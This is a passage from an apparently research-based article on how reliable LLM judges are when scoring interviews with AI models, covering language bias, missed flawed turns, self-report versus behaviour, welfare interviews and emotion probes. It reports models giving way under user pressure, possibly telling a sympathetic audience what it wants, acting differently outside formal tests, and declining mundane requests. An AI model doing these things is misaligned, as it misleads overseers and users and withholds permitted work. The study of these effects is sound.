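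*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared strategies for prompting judges on tasks such as summarisation and mathematics. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. Another 5.6% depended on which judge was paired with which strategy. For example, Gemma 27B gave much lower scores than the other judges when it received only plain instructions, but its scores fell within their range under the other strategies. A prompt that works well for one judge may therefore distort another's scores.

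One remedy is to try several equivalent wordings with every judge on a few pilot transcripts, and to replace any combination of judge and wording that gives unusual scores. Averaging over wordings makes the result depend less on any one wording, though the average could still be wrong. The remedy with the best evidence is still Huang and colleagues' rubric of countable behaviours, which brought strong judges into much closer agreement.

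Some judges give high scores to nearly everything, which makes it hard to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. In the blog post *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton tried to correct this by telling the judge to be "harsh but fair". The judge, GPT-OSS 120B, rated explanations that four models, including itself, had written for a text-classification task. The first prompt already asked for very critical evaluations, but adding three lines about harshness lowered most average scores and widened the spread of scores.

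The harsh prompt didn't affect all models equally. The four coherence averages had been between 4.84 and 4.89 out of 5. Three fell to between 4.31 and 4.50, while GPT-OSS's average for its own explanations fell to 3.63. Overton didn't check either set of scores against human ratings, so the wider spread may come from better judgement or from arbitrary deductions. Defining in the rubric what earns each score is safer than telling the judge to be strict. If a judge is equally harsh with every model, the correction for leniency is enough.

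### The language of the answer

Judges can score equally good answers differently depending on the language, so scores from interviews in different languages are not directly comparable. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had judges score the same answers in 23 languages. The average scores differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores, although models tend to perform worse in them.

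The judges also received the rubric in each language, so its translation may explain part of the difference. Translation can't explain all of it, because reward models, which output a score without a rubric, showed a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges give higher scores when they are less certain. Uncertainty did correlate with higher scores, but the language still made a difference after the researchers controlled for uncertainty.

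A common test of judges, asking them to choose between two answers in the same language, would miss this bias. The evaluators were usually right more than 90% of the time on this test. If a judge added half a point to every Hindi score, the same Hindi answer would still score higher in each pair, but a model interviewed in Hindi would look better than one interviewed in French.

The simplest solution is to interview every model in the same language. If a study has to compare languages, the researcher can have judges score translations of the same answers, estimate how much each language shifts the scores, and subtract that shift. In Zhou and colleagues' data, languages differed in how many answers passed a common threshold, and such a correction reduced these differences by 60.9% on average. The rest remains partly because the shift varies from answer to answer.

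### Missing the turn that matters

A model might defend its answer to the physics teacher for five turns and give in on the sixth. A judge that overlooks the sixth turn will score the model as firm. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on a similar problem. Each judge compared pairs of generated conversations about the same document, where one conversation had a flaw in a single turn, such as a contradiction of an earlier statement. To get credit, the judge had to choose the better conversation and identify both the flawed turn and the kind of flaw.

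Tang and colleagues rated judges and pairs on one scale, much as chess players are rated. A judge has a 50% chance of succeeding on a pair with the same rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating at 1959, Claude Opus 4.7 was at 1510, and GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest at 762. The hardest flaw to identify was answering an ambiguous question without asking for clarification, with a median rating of 1525. At these ratings, Gemini should fully identify a typical flaw of this kind about 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 about 48% and GPT-OSS-20B about 1%. Invented facts were much easier to catch, with a median of 849. The ratings exclude pairs on which every judge succeeded or every judge failed.

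In a smaller test, the judges scored each conversation on its own from 1 to 10, as in an interview study. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawed conversations more than four points lower on average than the good ones. For the three weakest judges, the difference was less than one point, which ordinary disagreement between judges could hide.

Tang and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes and wrote four new prompts to prevent them, including one with explicit decision rules and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning. None made it as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the original prompt, so the researchers recommend changing the judge rather than the prompt. They tested the new prompts on only one model, but the large differences between judges support the advice.

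A judge's rating also depends on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the main set and ranked second on it. When Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both. An independent judge always rates another model's words, so the lower ranks, seventh for GPT-5.5 and eleventh for Opus 4.7, better indicate how the two would do in an interview study.

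Researchers can run a similar check on their own material before choosing judges. They take a few transcripts in which the subject model holds firm, rewrite one turn in each so that the model gives in, and have each candidate judge score both versions. A judge whose scores hardly drop isn't suitable for that interview.

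## Do agreeing judges measure what the interview is about?

Judges can agree closely and still give a model the wrong score. They may all misread the transcript in the same way, for example by mistaking a long answer for a careful one. Or they may all read it correctly, but the transcript may be unrepresentative because the model behaves differently with ordinary users than in an interview.

### When judges misread the transcript

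The usual way to find out whether judges misread a text is to compare them with people. Contreras did this for the 25 models whose self-ratings turned out to be so inaccurate. Each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, which produced 2,500 answers. The three judges rated all of them, and the human raters rated 300 on the same five traits. Contreras then averaged the ratings for each model and compared the averages:

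| Correlation across 25 models | Judges and people | Self-report and judges | Self-report and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds its own judgement) | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | 0.63 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
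| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, extra offers) | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The average correlation of 0.51 between judges and people probably understates how well the judges rated the answers, because the human ratings were noisy too. For guardedness, that noise would have limited even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.79, so the judges' 0.63 is fairly good. For deference, the limit was about 0.56 and the judges reached only 0.25, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

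Deference is the trait closest to giving way under pressure, so this is a concern for the invented physics interview. When Contreras compared single answers instead of averages, judges' and people's ratings of deference correlated at just 0.14. People also often disagreed with each other about these answers. The judges' disagreement was at least a warning sign, since their ratings of deference correlated at only 0.32 with each other, compared with 0.83 for guardedness.

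Agreement between two automated measures can be more misleading. On responsiveness, the models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who had tested the questionnaire only against judges would have concluded that it worked. When Contreras controlled for features such as length and formatting, the correlation with the judges rose to 0.67, so those features don't explain the result. Contreras suggests that training may have given judges and subjects a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

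The evidence for this shared bias is only suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 for responsiveness was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it wouldn't be after correcting for tests of all five traits. If one real trait explained all three sets of ratings, the correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings should be at least about 0.3, the product of the other two correlations. It was lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be chance. An earlier version of the analysis had ruled out the single-trait explanation, until Contreras corrected an error in how it scored some items.

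The same pattern appears without any self-ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both also gave higher scores than people did on average, and comparing them only with each other would have hidden part of that error.

Judges can share a simple misreading of a trait. In Contreras's data, verbosity was supposed to mean padding, which a long answer may not contain. But the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges agreed with each other more on verbosity than on any other trait except guardedness, perhaps partly because their ratings all came close to a word count.

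*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge on scoring interpretations, which is closer to what an interview judge has to do. Five models each explained in one sentence what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, scored all 3,560 interpretations. Trained raters scored 60 of them, 12 from each model, with three raters per interpretation.

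The judge and the raters put the same two models, Command R+ and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the bottom, but the raters ranked GPT-5.1 first and the judge ranked it third. Han, Shin and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to screening out weak models than to replacing human judgement. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten, and the rank correlation of 0.60 wasn't significant (p = 0.28). Gemini's answers also often broke off mid-sentence, which a judge can detect without interpreting anything.

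Disagreements about single excerpts are more informative. When an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The raters gave this 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 because it added information "not explicitly stated". In another excerpt, a speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this 5 for faithfulness, while the raters gave it 2.22.

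Part of the problem was the rubric. The raters scored how well an interpretation captured meaning and nuance, while the judge used Amazon's ready-made criteria, which define faithfulness as avoiding unsupported information. A judge that marks down an inference is following those criteria. An interview rubric should therefore specify whether implied meaning counts. In the physics interview, for example, a model might reply, "You would know better than I do, of course," and change the subject. Most people would say it backed down, even though it never withdrew its answer.

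### When the transcript misrepresents the model

Even a judge that reads as well as a careful person can score only what the model wrote. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether changing what models say about themselves also changes their behaviour. They used three styles of prompt to instruct twelve models to take on an agreeable personality. The models rated themselves as much more agreeable under all three.

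The researchers then measured sycophancy. They gave each model a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model switched sides. The agreeable personality had little effect on switching, and the effect wasn't consistent across the three prompts. A second personality, with strong self-control, raised the models' self-rated self-control but had no significant effect on the risks they took in a card game.

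If an interviewer had asked these models how they handle disagreement, the models would probably have sounded very agreeable. Any number of judges could then have agreed on a high score, but users would have learned little from it about how often a model would change its mind.

One objection is that the study bases its expectations on research on people. Agreeable people tend to conform, but a model could be consistently agreeable without switching sides on a moral dilemma. In that case, the researchers chose the wrong task, and the model's self-description may still have been meaningful. The gap between self-description and behaviour may also be smaller in better models. The links between self-ratings and behaviour had the same direction as in people 82% of the time for Qwen3 235B, the only model clearly above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and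 Qwen models. All of these models are now old, and none used extended reasoning.

Contreras's results are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because they come from models available in early 2026 and concern habits specific to language models. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people who read its answers rated it as far more guarded.

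Questions that test behaviour directly, like the one from the physics teacher, avoid part of this problem. But a model may still recognise that an argument is staged, or hold firm on a textbook fact and give way on a user's business plan.

### The hard case of welfare interviews

The transcript is hardest to check when the interview is about the model's welfare, as in Anthropic's interviews with its Claude models. No one has an independent measure of how a model feels, if it feels anything.

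Critics argue that the models have learned which answers their developer approves of. This could happen even if nobody trained a model to say that it is content. A developer might adjust its training after seeing worrying self-reports, and its published assessments might end up in the training data of later models. Both could improve the reports without improving whatever they describe. Critics point out that some of Claude Opus 4.7's answers echo Anthropic's phrases and that it answers differently outside formal tests. They also find it suspicious that the model reacted emotionally in much the same way to neutral questions and to loaded ones that invited it to see the good side of its situation. They argue that someone who felt free to answer honestly would have resented the loaded questions.

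This last argument is weak, because a model with a settled view would also react the same way to both. Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, counting Claude Mythos Preview's resistance to rephrasing among its reasons to trust that model's self-reports slightly more than those of earlier models. If a rehearsed model is as likely as an honest one to give steady answers, those answers don't help tell the two apart.

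A learned answer can also be true, since people learn from others how to describe their pain. The critics' stronger point is that a model might give the same answer whether or not it was true, so the answer would not be evidence either way. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that he knows of no training that would be expected to make the reports less honest. His statement addresses deliberate coaching, but the critics worry mainly about indirect effects, which the company could easily overlook.

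Anthropic raises similar doubts in its system card for Mythos Preview, warning that a model describing itself may be repeating phrases memorised in training, performing emotions that training rewarded, or following the framing of the question. Some of its results support this warning. Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's frequent hedging about its experiences partly to training data about whether models are conscious. Self-rated sentiment also rose sharply with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which Claude's constitution was a large part of training, although Anthropic doesn't claim that one caused the other.

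A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between a measure for its own welfare and a small benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. With neutral wording, it chose the welfare measure 59% of the time. When the question came from "the Anthropic model welfare team", it chose that measure at least 83% of the time. The model may have been more candid with a sympathetic audience, or may have given the answer that audience seemed to want.

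The models' answers have become less formulaic. Claude Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers to questions about its situation with the same words, while no sequence of five words appeared in more than 8% of Mythos Preview's answers. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can learn an attitude without learning fixed phrases to express it.

### Emotion probes and judge scores

Anthropic used emotion probes to measure the emotion-related activity inside Mythos Preview that it compared with a judge's ratings of 450 answers. To build each probe, Anthropic ran the model on stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, and identified the pattern of activity that accompanies that emotion. The probe's reading is the strength of that pattern when the model processes other text. Artificially strengthening such a pattern can change what a model does, so the probes measure more than the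 wording of the text.

The correlation between the probe readings and the judge's scores was 0.46 for valence (how positive or negative the emotion was), 0.45 for depression and 0.18 for calm. The square of the correlation is the share of variance the two measures have in common, about 21% for valence and 3% for calm. With 450 answers, even a correlation of 0.18 is unlikely to be due to chance.

A weak correlation shows that the judge's score is a poor substitute for the probe reading on any single answer, but not which of the two is wrong. The judge may have missed an emotion that the text expresses, or the probe may have responded to one that the text only mentions. The model may also have expressed less than it represented internally, or the answers may have been too similar in tone for either measure to separate them well.

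A weak correlation also doesn't show that the model hides its feelings. Anthropic looked for signs of this in answers with strongly negative readings and found some internal activity related to performance and concealment. But in the published example, this activity mostly occurs where the model writes about "performing contentment", so it may only reflect the topic.

A strong correlation wouldn't have proved much about feelings either. Probe readings taken just before an answer help predict its emotional content, so they should correlate with the judge's scores even in a model that feels nothing. Anthropic treats agreement between probes, behaviour and self-reports as modest evidence that all three reflect something real about how the model processes its situation.

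### How to check validity

Blind human ratings test whether the judges misread the transcripts. The researcher gives a random sample of each subject model's transcripts to at least two people, who use the judges' rubric but don't see the judges' scores or the models' names. Like the judges, these raters see only the transcripts, so even perfect agreement with the judges can't show that the transcripts represent the model.

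The sample has to include every subject model because a judge may score some models' answers more accurately than others'. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 answers, including its own. An econometrician who hadn't seen its scores agreed with it on 90% of the answers they rated, with a kappa of 0.79. But all of those answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 under one set of conditions, as the paper acknowledges, so the check can't show how fairly Opus scored the other models or whether it favored its own answers.

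*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared its judge with three human raters on text that people had produced with GPT and Claude models. The judge scored the GPT text 0.33 points higher than the raters did, and the Claude text 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it would still be a reason for caution if a GPT model led a Claude model by only 0.1 points.

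The paper treats agreement among people as the practical ceiling for a judge. That ceiling is too low when the researcher compares the judge with the average of several raters, because an average is less noisy than one person's score. If three raters' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other, a judge that always gave the score they would reach without noise would correlate at about 0.87 with their average.

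The number of transcripts per model matters as much as the number of raters. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across transcripts. With 12 transcripts per model, as in the study of teacher interviews, the average difference for each model is uncertain by almost a point either way. With 100, it is uncertain by about 0.3 points. The researcher should also read the transcripts with the largest disagreements because, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* points out, a judge can match people on average but have trouble with different cases than they do.

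Transcripts with a planted trait also test for misreading, and they need no human raters because the researcher knows the right answer in advance. Rewriting one turn so that the model gives in shows whether a judge notices the trait at all. To find out whether the judge confuses it with something else, the researcher can vary both features separately:

| Invented mean scores for firmness (1 to 10) | Keeps its answer | Gives way |
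|---|---|---|
| Blunt tone | 9 | 6 |
| Polite tone | 7 | 4 |

Giving way lowers the score by three points in either tone, so this judge's scores do reflect it. But politeness also lowers the score by two points, whether or not the model gives way. A blunt model that gives way scores 6, almost as much as a polite model that keeps its answer. The researcher could add a line about tone to the rubric and run the test again.

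An easy way to give a model a trait is to instruct the model to adopt it. In the experiment with agreeable personalities, however, the instruction changed the models' descriptions of themselves much more than their behaviour. Transcripts of interviews with models instructed this way can show that judges recognise agreeableness in text, but not that an interview would detect an agreeable model.

To find out whether the transcript misrepresents the model, the researcher has to predict the model's behaviour outside the interview. For firmness, each subject model could check students' homework in fresh sessions while a user insists on a wrong answer. A program can record how often the model's final answer is still right, so this part needs no judge. If the interview is valid, models with high firmness scores should give way less often.

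A prediction could fail because of the interview, the judges or the homework test. If blind human ratings have already confirmed the judges' reading, the fault is probably in the interview, or in a homework test that measures something other than firmness. Testing the prediction also requires many models. With ten, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50.

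Behaviour can't settle whether a model feels something, but a researcher can test the model's statements about its preferences. Eleos AI Research, the outside group that assessed two earlier versions of Mythos Preview, compared its stated preferences with its choices. According to Anthropic's summary, the stated preferences were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted what the model chose. It tended to report preferring creative and complex tasks without choosing them over concrete and simple ones. When Anthropic had the model pick one of two tasks and complete it, the choices did favour difficult tasks, so the result may depend on the version of the model or on how the test offers the choice.

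Another of its statements matched its behavior better. One version of the model had said that it wrote upbeat corporate text reluctantly. Eleos found that the model wrote such text without protest when instructed to. When told that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these requests but not other mundane ones.
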